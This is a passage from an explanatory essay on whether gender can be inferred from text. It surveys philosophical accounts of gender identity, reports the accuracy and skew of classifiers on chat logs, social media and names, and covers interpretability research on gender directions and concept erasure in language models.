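The calculations so far treat gender identity like blood type, as a fact about a person that exists whether or not anyone knows it. Some philosophers think a person's own statement about their gender has a different standing.

Talia Mae Bettcher's *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) argues that trans politics should proceed on the principle that trans people have authority over their own gender. Turyn's *Gender and First-Person Authority* explains two ways to understand such authority. On the epistemic view, people are the best source of information about their own minds because they have better access to them than anyone else does. On the ethical view, others should respect what people say about themselves because people are autonomous, even if they sometimes get it wrong. Bettcher chose the ethical view because self-deception and wishful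 thinking are too common for the epistemic one to hold. If authority depended only on being well informed, a perceptive observer could take it away.

Turyn retells Bettcher's example of a couple on a date. Aaron notices that Ben is tapping his foot impatiently. Aaron may ask whether Ben wants to go home, but if Ben says no, Aaron would be wrong to tell him that he does. The tapping is still evidence about what Ben wants, but Bettcher objects that Aaron would be trying to decide something that is for Ben to decide. By the same reasoning, a classifier may pick up real clues to someone's gender identity, but its output doesn't give anyone grounds to overrule what that person says about it.

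Turyn thinks the ethical view, as philosophers usually state it, is too weak because it covers only behaviour. In one example, Dana meets Chris, who is non-binary, and politely uses "they" all evening while believing that Chris is really a man. Turyn argues that Dana still wrongs Chris, and that what people say about their gender should guide what others believe as well as how they act. A website that addressed a customer correctly while its advertising system kept an inferred label of "male" would be open to a similar objection.

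Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, goes further, using Bettcher's own account. On that account, when someone in certain trans communities says "I am a woman", she is taking on a category as a way of making sense of her life and her reasons for acting, rather than reporting a fact that already existed. If she succeeds, that makes her a woman. Transgender Map's *Talia Mae Bettcher* says that in those communities, "x is a woman" works like "x is sad" rather than "x is tall".

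If Woollard is right, nobody can correctly believe that a person has a gender that the person has not yet claimed. An outsider can justifiably believe, at most, that it would make sense for the person to claim it. Woollard gives the example of Sam, who sincerely said she was a man until she came out as a trans woman in 2022. In 2020, Sam talks about gender with her friend Anna, a trans woman who recognises some of her own earlier experiences in what Sam says. Anna may tentatively believe that Sam might not be a man and could identify as a woman or perhaps as non-binary, but not that Sam already is a woman. A program with access to Sam's messages from 2020 would be in a weaker position than Anna, because Woollard's case for allowing Anna's tentative belief rests partly on Sam having willingly confided in her.

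This authority has limits. Woollard accepts that a claim can fail, as when people say they identify as attack helicopters in order to mock trans people. Another example is defence lawyers' claim that the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022 was non-binary. Woollard doubts that this claim was sincere and argues that it may well have failed even if it was, because the attack was almost incompatible with it. In ordinary cases, showing that a claim has failed would take detailed knowledge of someone's life and how they understand it. Outsiders rarely have that knowledge or a right to it, and a few paragraphs of text would fall far short of providing it.

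Other philosophers reject parts of this picture. *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) objects that the epistemic view credits people with unrealistic reliability about themselves and that the ethical view demands too much of everyone else. Woollard reports that Bettcher again rejects epistemic authority in a 2025 book, pointing out that many trans people are mistaken about their gender for part of their lives and that other trans people are often good at noticing this. If that is right, an outsider's guess can occasionally be better informed than a person's current statement, and the reasons for deferring to the statement are moral.

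Bettcher's account is also limited to how some trans communities use words like "woman". She holds that in the wider society the same words convey information about a person's body. She regards that practice as abusive and mistaken, but does not deny that it is widespread.

*Toward an account of gender identity* (Jenkins, 2018) bases gender identity on experience more than on declaration. On its "norm-relevancy" account, to have a female gender identity is to experience the norms that a society attaches to women as relevant to oneself. *Recent Work on Gender Identity and Gender* (Cosker-Rowland, 2023) gives the example of the norm that women should shave their legs. A woman can find this norm relevant and still refuse to follow it, so her behaviour alone does not show whether she has a female gender identity.

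Jenkins's account implies that people can be mistaken about their own gender identity, which leaves something for an outsider to discover. Jenkins considers this implication as an objection and tries to answer it. A diary might contain good evidence of which norms its author feels subject to, while a short professional biography would contain very little. Jenkins still wants any definition of gender identity to be compatible with respect for first-person authority, and Turyn quotes her as saying that it is ethically bad not to treat people's own statements as decisive.

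### Gender as acts, social position or sex

Other accounts do not start from an inner identity at all, and they change what a marker in a text is evidence of.

Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, described gender as a "stylized repetition of acts". Butler argued that gestures, clothes and ways of speaking, repeated over time and under threat of punishment, produce the impression of an underlying gender, rather than expressing one that is already there as people usually assume. On this view, gender is "real only to the extent that it is performed". Someone who cross-dresses on stage may win applause, while the same person on a bus may face fear or violence, because the other passengers have no theatrical convention by which to treat it as only an act. Butler concluded that this person's gender is as real as anyone else's.

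On this view, writing in a recognisably feminine way is one of the acts that make up a gender, not just a sign of one. Markers in a text therefore seem very close to gender itself. But Butler also held that there is no prior identity against which to measure an act, and that genders are neither true nor false. If so, a classifier could recognise a style that readers associate with women, but there would be no hidden fact about the writer's gender against which to measure its accuracy.

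Jennifer McKitrick built a more measurable theory on Butler's work. According to Cosker-Rowland, McKitrick holds that to have a given gender identity is to be disposed to act in ways associated with that gender in one's surroundings. If so, a large enough sample of someone's writing could be direct evidence of their identity. George and Briggs, in *Science Fiction Double Feature*, would disagree, since they hold that a person's gender does not depend on conforming to the stereotypes of their time and place. A woman who writes in a style most readers associate with men is still a woman, and a classifier that relies on style will tend to misclassify her.

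Sally Haslanger defines gender by how society treats people. On her account, as Cosker-Rowland describes it, women are people whom society systematically subordinates because of bodily features, observed or imagined, that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction. A colleague's use of "she" in a biography would then be fairly direct evidence of the subject's gender, because it shows how at least one other person classifies them. The subject's own statement would be less direct evidence and could be wrong. Jenkins and other critics object that the account excludes trans women whom others do not perceive as female.

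People can also treat the same person differently in different places. In an example from the philosopher Ásta, which Cosker-Rowland retells, a programmer's colleagues treat them as a man. At the bar after work they count as neither a man nor a woman, and at their grandmother's, the family expects them to do chores with the women. On Ásta's view, which Robin Dembroff broadly shares, people have a gender only relative to a context. The programmer's work emails, messages to friends and family letters might then suggest different genders without any of the texts being misleading. A dataset that gives each person one permanent label could not represent these differences.

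Sex-based accounts hold that biological features such as chromosomes make someone a woman or a man. Cosker-Rowland cites the philosophers Alex Byrne and Kathleen Stock as holding this view. Byrne defends the dictionary definition of a woman as an adult human female. On this view, pronouns and a person's own statement are usually reliable evidence of sex, but neither settles the question, so a classifier could in principle be right about someone whose own statement is wrong.

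A defender of a sex-based account would also count different errors in the invented case. The classifier would be right about all 14 non-binary people if the pronouns in their biographies matched their sex, but wrong about any trans women and trans men among the other 980.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to defining gender by identity because some people with severe cognitive disabilities have little or no language and may have no sense of themselves as a man or a woman. She argues that they still have genders, since disabled women in this position suffer more gendered violence and forced sterilisation than disabled men do. Accounts based on sex or social treatment can explain this, unlike those based only on what people say or think about themselves. These people will never report their own gender, so the only text about it will be what others write, for instance in care records.

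The main objection to sex-based accounts is that they imply trans women are not women. Some philosophers consider this reason enough to reject the accounts, and many defenders accept the implication. No amount of text would settle the disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every fact about a person's life and body and still disagree about whether she is a woman.

Language models already lean toward one of these views. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested 16 models and found that they tend to treat gender as two categories tied to biological sex, and that larger models make this association more strongly. This tendency reflects the models' training text and doesn't support either view. But a developer who builds a gender classifier on such a model starts with that tendency, whatever the developer means by "gender".

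### Objections to the limits

Text can be evidence of a person's gender identity even though it doesn't show it directly. People constantly reason from what they can observe to what they cannot, as when a doctor hears a cough and a crackling chest and infers pneumonia without seeing the lungs. It would be odd to forbid this for gender alone. "She" in a biography is strong evidence that its subject is a woman, and the 980 correct answers in the invented case are not luck.

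The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the answer. An X-ray can show that either the doctor or the patient was wrong. If Woollard is right about gender, there is usually no equivalent test, so an outsider who wants to check a guess about someone's identity has to ask the person or find out what they have said. On Jenkins's account or a sex-based one, there is a further fact to discover, but text is a poor way to discover it. A long conversation would work better on Jenkins's account, and a medical examination would work better on a sex-based one.

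Woollard's restriction on outsiders also affects fewer cases than it may seem to. Most people whose gender a program guesses have told others what it is many times, and the program lacks those statements. Predicting what such a person has said is much like predicting how they voted. Sam's situation in 2020 was different, because the only statement to predict was that she was a man. A program that answered "woman" would have been wrong by her self-report in 2020 but right by her self-report in 2022.

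Some texts contain an explicit statement of gender identity. If a profile says "I'm a non-binary teacher", a program can repeat the person's own answer rather than infer it from indirect signs, so the ceiling on accuracy for that profile is close to 100%. The program still has to work out whether the speaker is the author or a character, and whether the remark is a joke.

Texts that clearly state the writer's gender raise the average ceiling on accuracy only in proportion to how common they are. If 5% of texts contained such a statement and the ceiling for the rest were 80%, the overall ceiling would be 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 80% = 81%. High accuracy on profiles with a self-description is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on the others.

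Language models raise a more interesting difficulty, because they can learn facts about particular people during training. Given the name of a well-known novelist, a model may recall an interview in which the novelist discussed their gender. The data processing inequality, as stated above, assumed that the classifier used nothing but the text. If W stands for the values that the model acquired in training, the correct version is

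I(G; Ĝ) ≤ I(G; X, W).

If the training data covers someone in detail, the text and W together may reveal far more than the text alone. Removing markers from a test may therefore not remove the information. *Bias in Bios* took its biographies from Common Crawl, which developers also use to train language models. A model given one of these biographies without its pronouns may have trained on the original, and a distinctive career history may be enough for it to recall "she".

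Recall is unlikely to help much with people who have left little public trace. Pipal and colleagues used Haiku to guess the race of North Carolina voters. Its accuracy was not clearly different for people who registered before and after its training data ended, so it does not seem to have relied on remembering individual records. A model could also recall facts about the wrong person when a name is common, such as Nancy Lee. A remembered fact may also be out of date, since someone who has transitioned may still appear in old articles under a former name and pronoun.

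A guess cannot contain more information than its inputs, and this rule still holds when a classifier uses self-descriptions or recall, because each is an additional input. The rule also holds under any theory of gender. G can stand for identity, social position or sex, and each will have its own ceiling for a given kind of text. The limit that comes from labels is less general. It applies only where the labels record something other than what the researcher wants to know, and careful self-reports can remove it for identity. The authority of a person's own word is the most disputed of the three limits, and people who define gender by sex have no reason to accept it. Those who do accept it can agree that a classifier may guess correctly, but they would deny that its guess counts for anything against the person's own sincere answer, except in rare cases like the ones Woollard describes.

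## How accurate are guesses from text, and who is misread?

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to identify the gender of unknown writers by computer. This is a form of author profiling, which means guessing an author's characteristics from a text. In 2002, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni reported in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* that a program using simple features of vocabulary and grammar could identify the author's gender in about 80% of formal documents.

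Two studies from 2014 looked at people whose gender is misread from their writing. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen trained a classifier on the tweets of 14,000 Twitter users. Those whose language departed from the pattern for their gender also had fewer contacts of their own gender, so the departures were not just random variation. Nguyen and colleagues found that human readers make mistakes too. They had people guess the gender of Twitter users from tweets alone, and more than 10% of the users did not write in the way the crowd associated with their sex.

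Results since then have varied widely. *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models* (Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić, 2024) cites a survey of the field in which accuracy ranges from 52% to 91%, depending on the kind of text and the program.

Until recently, anyone who wanted a gender classifier had to train it on labelled texts similar to those they wanted to classify. Now a user can paste text into a general-purpose language model and ask for the writer's gender, without training the model for the task. There is also far more revealing text to classify, because people discuss their work, health and families with chatbots for months, and companies and researchers keep and share the records.

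### A thousand ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested how much a language model can infer about people from their anonymised chat logs. The researchers paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and analysed those of 1,057 people. The gender labels came from the crowdworking platform, which recorded everyone as male or female. The study therefore cannot show how the model classifies non-binary people, or whether it classifies transgender people differently.

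The researchers kept only the users' messages, not ChatGPT's replies. They then had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B flag every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. Finally, they gave the rest of each history to the same model and asked it to explain its reasoning in two or three sentences and answer "Male" or "Female". Because one model did both jobs, the guesser had no abilities that the filter lacked.

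The counts below follow from the rates and errors that the study reports.

| Model's answer | 697 men | 360 women |
|---|---|---|
| "Male" | 623 | 165 |
| "Female" | 56 | 181 |
| No usable answer | 18 | 14 |

The model correctly identified 623 of 697 men (a recall of 0.89) and 181 of 360 women (0.50). It classified 46% of the women as men and gave no usable answer for another 4%, though the study's abstract describes half of the women as being taken for men.

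Zaman and Garimella's headline figure is a weighted F1 of 0.76. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the people given a label who really have it. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both numbers are high. Precision was 623/788, or 0.79, for "male" and 181/237, or 0.76, for "female", so F1 was 0.84 for men and 0.61 for women. The weighted version averages the two in proportion to the size of each group: (697 × 0.84 + 360 × 0.61) / 1,057 = 0.76.

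A program that always answered "male" would be correct for 66% of these people, but its weighted F1 would be only 0.52 because its F1 for women would be zero. The language model scored clearly higher than that, and clearly higher than the 0.64 reached by a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on the same users' words, topics and punctuation.

Weighted F1 can still be high when a model misclassifies much of the smaller group. For 212 of the Indian participants, 174 men and 38 women, the model's weighted F1 was 0.88, up from 0.76, but recall for women was 0.53, hardly better than before. The score rose mainly because men made up 82% of this group and the model correctly classified 97% of them.

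### Why the women were misclassified

Zaman and Garimella tested whether more text helps by giving the model the first 5% of each user's history, then the first 10%, and so on. It classified 72.8% of users correctly after the first 5% and 76.1% after the whole history. Recall for women was 46% after a quarter of the history, 51% after half and 50% after all of it. Since the second half did not improve recall for women, a shortage of text cannot be the main reason the model misses them.

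The researchers think the model treats technical topics as a sign that the user is male. They read 200 of its written justifications for gender guesses, which repeatedly cited programming, Linux, cybersecurity, finance and business plans as reasons for answering "male". The errors fit this explanation, since the model misidentified 46% of women as men but only 8% of men as women.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it comes partly from the model's explanations of its own answers. Such explanations do not always give the real basis for an answer, and the study does not compare error rates for women who discussed technical topics with those for women who did not. A general leaning towards "male" would produce some of the same pattern. The model answered "male" for 77% of the users it labelled. Two-thirds of the participants were men, so a classifier designed only to maximise accuracy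 would answer "male" whenever the evidence was weak. But the model had no information about that proportion, so its leaning probably came from training.

Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and stronger models may do better. In a check on 100 users, accuracy rose with model size, from 62% for a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to 76% for Llama-3.3 with 70 billion. The sample is too small to conclude much from the differences between the models in that range. Zaman and Garimella note that commercial models might infer more than Llama, or might refuse to answer.

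Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash left most of the Chinese names in Pipal and colleagues' study unlabelled. Among names that belong mainly to women, Haiku labelled only 10.4% as female and Gemini 40.8%, compared with 61.6% for the lookup service Genderize.io. Most of the names they did label female belonged mainly to women (91.7% for Haiku and 87.9% for Gemini, compared with 69.2% for Genderize.io). A model that often declines to guess thus makes fewer false statements about individual women but leaves most women out of the count. Both models are small and cheap, and names contain much less information than months of conversation, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do with a chat history.

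### Transgender and non-binary speakers

Knupleš and colleagues collected 6,172 transcripts of videos by 168 YouTubers to test whether language models distinguish more than two genders. They took gender labels from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the speakers into five groups. For each transgender or non-binary speaker, they looked for cisgender speakers of the same nationality and similar age and popularity.

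| Group | Speakers | Average segments per speaker in the balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cis men | 79 | 82 |
| Cis women | 55 | 118 |
| Non-binary people | 15 | 432 |
| Trans women | 13 | 498 |
| Trans men | 6 | 1,080 |

The researchers cut the transcripts into short segments and drew 6,478 from each group, which was all they had for trans men. (The averages in the last column are 6,478 divided by the number of speakers in each group.) They passed each segment through an existing language model, averaged the model's internal values for the words and trained a probe to predict the speaker's group from that average. The language models, from the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, are much smaller and older than today's chatbots.

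With five equal groups, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.2. The best probe reached about 0.7. When the researchers trained the language model itself on the task, instead of only training a probe on its internal values, the largest models came close to 0.8 for four of the five groups. Cis women and non-binary people were the hardest to identify in every version of the experiment. The best-scoring probe often confused cis women with cis men, and it labelled some segments from every other group as non-binary.

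How far these scores reflect gender depends on how the researchers split the data. They apparently assigned segments at random, 80% to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to the test, without keeping each speaker's segments together. If so, an average trans man had more than 800 segments in the training data and about 100 in the test. A probe could then score well by recognising six individuals from their favourite subjects and turns of phrase, and learning that all six are labelled "trans man".

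Knupleš and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by masking the words that each YouTuber used unusually often, such as "teehee" in one speaker's sign-off. This removed about 14% of all the words and lowered F1 by only about 0.05. However, the probe may still have recognised individuals by their sentence rhythm, habitual fillers or remaining topics, which the masking did not remove.

Speaker recognition cannot fully explain the results, because it should work best for the groups with the fewest speakers. Trans men and trans women fit that pattern, since they were among the easiest to identify. But cis men were also easy to identify, although there were 79 of them, and non-binary people were hard to identify, although there were only 15. To remove the effect of speaker recognition, researchers would have to train the classifier on some speakers and test it on others. With six trans men, they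 could hold back only one or two for testing, and the result would depend heavily on which ones they chose.

The labels are also uncertain. They record what Wikidata's editors entered, and the researchers counted everyone listed simply as "female" or "male" as cisgender, so they would have put a trans woman listed as "female" in the wrong group. For four people with two recorded genders, they kept the more recent one.

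Even if the scores were entirely about gender, they would not carry over to a real population, where the groups are far from equal in size. Suppose a classifier is tested on five groups that each supply a fifth of the texts. It correctly labels 70% of the texts by non-binary people, and 70% of its "non-binary" labels are right. For every 100 texts by non-binary people there are 400 by others, and it wrongly labels 30 of those 400, or 7.5%, "non-binary". If only 100 of 10,000 texts were by non-binary people, the same classifier would correctly label 70 of them but wrongly label about 740 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one in eleven of its "non-binary" labels would be right.

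### Three gender analysers on the market

Several companies and hobbyists offer tools that guess an author's gender from a pasted text. In *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) audited two commercial tools, uClassify and Readable, and a free one, HackerFactor's Gender Guesser, which applies fixed weights to particular words. Readable and HackerFactor both advertise 70% accuracy.

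The researchers ran the tools on 660,000 comments from Reddit and about two million posts from the blogging site Tumblr. The next table gives recall for comments by men and women.

| Tool | Reddit, men | Reddit, women | Tumblr, men | Tumblr, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 15.5% | 88.8% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 36.9% | 46.2% |
| HackerFactor | 55.2% | 58.5% | 42.8% | 54.4% |

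With men and women weighted equally, the three tools together were right about 53% of the time on Reddit and 47.5% on Tumblr. Jaiswal and colleagues call the Tumblr result worse than a coin toss. The comparison is slightly unfair to Readable, which can also answer "neutral", because every such answer counts as an error. But none of the tools came near 70% accuracy.

uClassify's errors run in the opposite direction from those in the ChatGPT study. It labels so many texts "female" that it finds nearly all the women but misses more than four in five men. Its recall for women alone would make it look excellent. Classifiers don't always mistake women for men more often than the reverse, so anyone using one has to check which error it makes more often on the texts in question.

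None of the tools has a "non-binary" label. uClassify labelled more than 91% of the comments by non-binary people "female". Readable also labelled these comments "female" most often, at over 47%, and labelled only about 17% "neutral". The paper is inconsistent about whether HackerFactor labelled them male or female more often.

The Reddit labels are weak. Just over 20% of the comments had a gender label from the commenter. For the rest, the researchers assumed that everyone commenting in a forum for men was a man, and likewise for women and non-binary people. Any woman who commented in a men's forum would be labeled a man, and a tool that classified her correctly would be marked wrong. The Tumblr labels are better because they come from the gender or pronouns that bloggers gave in their profiles, but the tools did no better there.

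Jaiswal and colleagues then trained a classifier with "non-binary" as a third option, starting from BERT, an early language model. On Reddit, it was right 84.4% of the time overall and 93% of the time for comments by non-binary people. They present these results as proof that an inclusive gender analyser is easy to build. On Tumblr, its accuracy was 67.1%. When they trained it on one site and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 37% and 38%, not much better than guessing among three options.

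They found a similar contrast when they gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 1,500 texts from each site. It classified 75.7% of the Reddit comments and 39.7% of the Tumblr posts correctly, with no training on either. Its recall for non-binary people was 87.8% on Reddit and 48.2% on Tumblr. This is most likely because a comment in a forum for non-binary people is often about being non-binary, while a non-binary blogger on Tumblr may be writing about anything. If so, the 93% measures how well the classifier recognises a forum, and the classifier would be of little use to a non-binary person who writes about gardening.

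### First names

For many people, a first name is a better clue to gender than pages of their prose. In *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues (2022) studied whether women and men in Washington, DC use buses differently. They looked up the first names on 1.9 million registered fare cards, using Genderize.io and then a US government list of baby names. The guesses matched 94% of the self-reports that the transit agency had for about 5,000 customers, which is accurate enough to be useful for comparing the journeys of large groups.

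The largest check against self-reports is *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* by Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023). They surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared 19,924 scholars' answers with the output of four name tools. The most popular tool, Genderize.io, misclassified 4.6% of these scholars.

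The classifier misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, at rates of roughly 6.5% and 2%. Among Chinese scholars, it misclassified 43% of the women and 13% of the men. Women made up 76% of the misclassified Chinese scholars and 88% of the Vietnamese, but only 46% of the Japanese, so no single correction for errors against women would work for all three groups.

The tools can only label people male or female, so they misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. Among White scholars, whose names the tools handled well, non-binary people accounted for 30% of the errors.

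Genderize.io also misclassified 57% of the survey's 97 transgender respondents, or about 55 people. Of these, 92% (about 51) were also non-binary, and the tool could not have classified them correctly. That leaves about 4 errors among some 46 trans men and trans women, or about one in ten. This is still higher than the rate for scholars in general, but the numbers are too small for a precise comparison. Many trans people choose a first name that fits their gender, and a name tool will usually classify them correctly if they publish under it.

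Adding other evidence can make a system more accurate on average without helping non-binary people. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, labelled 5,670 computer science professors by gender to study who publishes with whom. They accepted a name tool's answer if it was confident enough, with a stricter threshold for East Asian names. For the rest, they used student coders' judgements of the professors' photographs.

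This procedure correctly labelled 794 of the 811 professors who answered a survey question about their gender, or 98%. It mislabelled all 15 non-binary respondents but only two of the others, both men for whom the coders had found no photograph. The 98% slightly overstates the procedure's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the thresholds to fit the same survey.

The coders had marked three of the 15 as "Non-Binary / Uncertain", but the name tool came first and had already labelled those three as men or women. Reversing the order would not clearly have been better, because the coders' category combined being non-binary with being hard to classify. They may have marked the three correctly only because they were unsure about a photograph.

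The good results depend on the population as well as the tool. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of the use of names in language research, reports that overall error rates for guessing gender or race from names range from 4.6% to 86%. It argues that nobody can estimate the error in a new setting without asking some of the people concerned, and that readers should not take results seriously without this check. That standard seems right for claims about particular groups, where the error could be 2% or 43%. Abdelhalim and colleagues, and Barnes and colleagues, could give an accuracy figure only because they had asked the people concerned.

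Researchers often discard names whose gender is uncertain. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared Genderize.io with two rival services and found that strict confidence thresholds reduced mistakes among the remaining names but increased the overall error rate when unclassified people were counted as errors. The thresholds disproportionately removed people from Asian countries.

### Which cues carry the signal

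A classifier could use explicit statements, style or topic to guess gender, and stereotypes could affect how it uses any of them. The experiments only partly separate these influences.

Explicit statements of gender are the strongest evidence, but people seldom make them. Of the 1.24 million unfiltered messages donated by Zaman and Garimella's participants, fewer than 1,200, about one in a thousand, were mainly disclosures of gender. The model still classified three-quarters of the users correctly after such statements were removed.

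However, some nearly explicit markers probably survived the filter. Its instructions gave examples such as "I am a man" and "as a mother", but did not mention grammar. In Portuguese, the language of many of the Brazilian participants, a tired woman writes "cansada" and a tired man "cansado", so an adjective can reveal the gender of someone who never mentions it. The study does not give gender results by country, so there is no way to tell how much such markers helped.

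The evidence that topic matters is stronger. A classifier that scored 84% on Reddit but 37% on Tumblr must have learned mostly what people discuss in particular forums, or how they talk there, rather than a way of writing that men, women or non-binary people keep across sites. Among the YouTubers, too, trans and non-binary speakers talked more about gender identity, sexuality and inclusion, while cisgender speakers talked more about sport, travel and food.

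It is harder to tell how much style contributes. Koppel and colleagues' early result suggests that grammar helps, at least in formal prose, but HackerFactor's fixed word weights did little better than chance on social media. The YouTube probe kept most of its accuracy when favourite words were masked, but it could have been using gendered style, leftover topics or the voices of individual speakers. Style and subject matter are also hard to separate in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, even with names and pronouns deleted.

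A stereotype is an association that a model brings to the text, and it can be statistically useful. Zaman and Garimella's conventional classifier learned its associations from the participants and did worse than Llama, whose associations came from its general training. Llama was also right, in most of the Google and YouTube search histories they tested, to treat skincare, bridal wear and recipes as signs of a woman, and cricket, engineering exams and vehicle maintenance as signs of a man.

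The same associations determine whom the model misclassifies. It got the gender wrong for women who searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications, and for men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs or arts and crafts. Reading more of such a person's history does not help if the rest covers the same interests.

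## What is the "gender" that researchers find inside a language model?

Llama could treat skincare searches as a sign of a woman only because training had left some trace of that association in the model. Researchers look for such traces in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. What they report as a "gender direction" or "gender neurons" depends heavily on how they sorted their texts beforehand, so it may not be the model's own idea of gender.

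### From labelled biographies to a direction

The usual procedure starts with texts that already have gender labels. In the *Bias in Bios* data, the label is based on whether the biography says "she" or "he". The researcher runs each biography through the language model and records the internal values at some stage of the computation. For BERT, this gives a list of 768 numbers per biography. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the label from the list.

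A linear probe works like the word-weight classifier, but it uses the model's internal values instead of words. Its total is s = θ·x + b, where x is the list of values, θ is the list of weights, θ·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible values. Moving a text's values along this direction shifts the probe's output toward "she" and away from "he".

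A high score shows that the label can be read from the values, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. To test for use, the researcher changes the values and lets the model continue from there. One common change removes the direction altogether:

x′ = x − (θ·x / θ·θ) θ.

After this, θ·x′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives them all the same answer. If the model's own output, such as the occupation it predicts, also changes, something along that direction was helping to produce it.

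The labels shape the result when the researcher sorts the texts and when the probe learns to match them. Recording the model's internal values requires no labels, and neither does changing them, but the researcher changes them along the direction the probe learned from the labels. If the researcher had sorted the same biographies by whether their subjects had children, the procedure would have produced a parenthood direction. If the "she" biographies include more nurses than the others, the gender direction will partly reflect nursing.

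A direction also has only two ends. A biography that uses "they" and a weather forecast may both get totals near zero, which the probe converts into probabilities of about 50%. The probe therefore cannot distinguish a person who is neither a man nor a woman from a text with no person in it.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) takes some care with this dependence on labels. It trains a probe to classify a story's protagonist as female or male, using labels extracted from the same stories. The full stories contain names and gendered words, so the study treats success on them only as a check that the probe works. Its main test first deletes the names and a fixed list of gendered words. Even then, a good score would show only that the remaining wording correlates with the label.

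### Features that nobody labelled

Some methods find structure in a model without using gender labels at all. A single internal value usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's values as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and high total activity, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given word. Researchers work out what a feature does by reading the passages where it is most active and checking which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

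Marks, Rager and colleagues applied this to the biographies in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as the model has values at each point. They trained a classifier on top of the model to tell professors from nurses, but showed it only male professors and female nurses, so nothing in its training could indicate whether it should learn occupation or gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

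Marks and colleagues found 67 features that influenced the classifier, read through them and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation. Many of these responded to gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A few other features were related to occupation, including one for nursing terms and another for passages about science and academia. They then set the 55 features to zero and repeated the test.

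| Classifier | Answers that match the occupation | Answers that match the gender label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on all four groups from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The last column counts "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Because the four groups are equal in size, the two figures in the first row show which groups the errors were in. The original classifier was right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the male nurses and female professors. After the edit, it was right about 92.5% of the first two groups and 84.5% of the other two.

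This is good evidence that the features matter to the classifier, and the researchers didn't need gender labels to find them. But many of the features are word detectors. A person reading the examples decided that those detectors were about gender, and a score based on pronoun labels confirmed it. A larger model may well have more abstract features than one with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's values, which remains uninterpreted.

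Other studies search for the parts of a model that produce gendered words. *GKnow* (2026) traces how a model arrives at its predictions. It covers only two grammatical genders, partly because the models it examines rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, which leaves few such predictions to trace. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) adds a gender-neutral category. It switches off "gender neurons" while a model rewrites sentences in a gendered or gender-neutral tone, then counts the gendered terms in the result. But "gender-neutral" here describes how a text is written, so it can apply to a biography of a man.

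### What concept erasure guarantees

Removing one direction may not remove all the information about a label, because a new probe may still predict the label from another direction. An early remedy was to train a probe, remove its direction and repeat. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a game in which one side looks for the linear probe that best predicts the label, and the other looks for the few directions whose removal most worsens that probe's predictions.

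Such methods protect only against linear probes. Suppose that after erasure one value is 0 for every "he" biography, while for "she" biographies it is −1 in half and 1 in the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so logistic regression can do no better than give every text the same probability. But a rule that checks whether the value is 0 gets every label right.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tried to close this gap by making the whole spread of values, not only the average, the same for both labels. The method keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. The paper tested it on BERT's values for the biographies by trying to recover gender with nonlinear classifiers.

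| BERT's values | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| After erasure, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| After erasure, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Chance accuracy for gender was 53.5%. The starting gender accuracy was presumably so high because the biographies still contained the pronouns from which the labels came. Bringing gender accuracy within 2.4 points of chance lowered occupation accuracy by 14.5 points, and bringing it 1.8 points closer lowered occupation accuracy by another 11.4.

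Completely erasing information about the gender label also removes some information about occupation. Most surgeons in the biographies are men, so anyone who can tell that a person is a surgeon can guess "man" and usually match the label. By the data processing inequality, values that contain no information about the label cannot fully reveal an occupation correlated with it.

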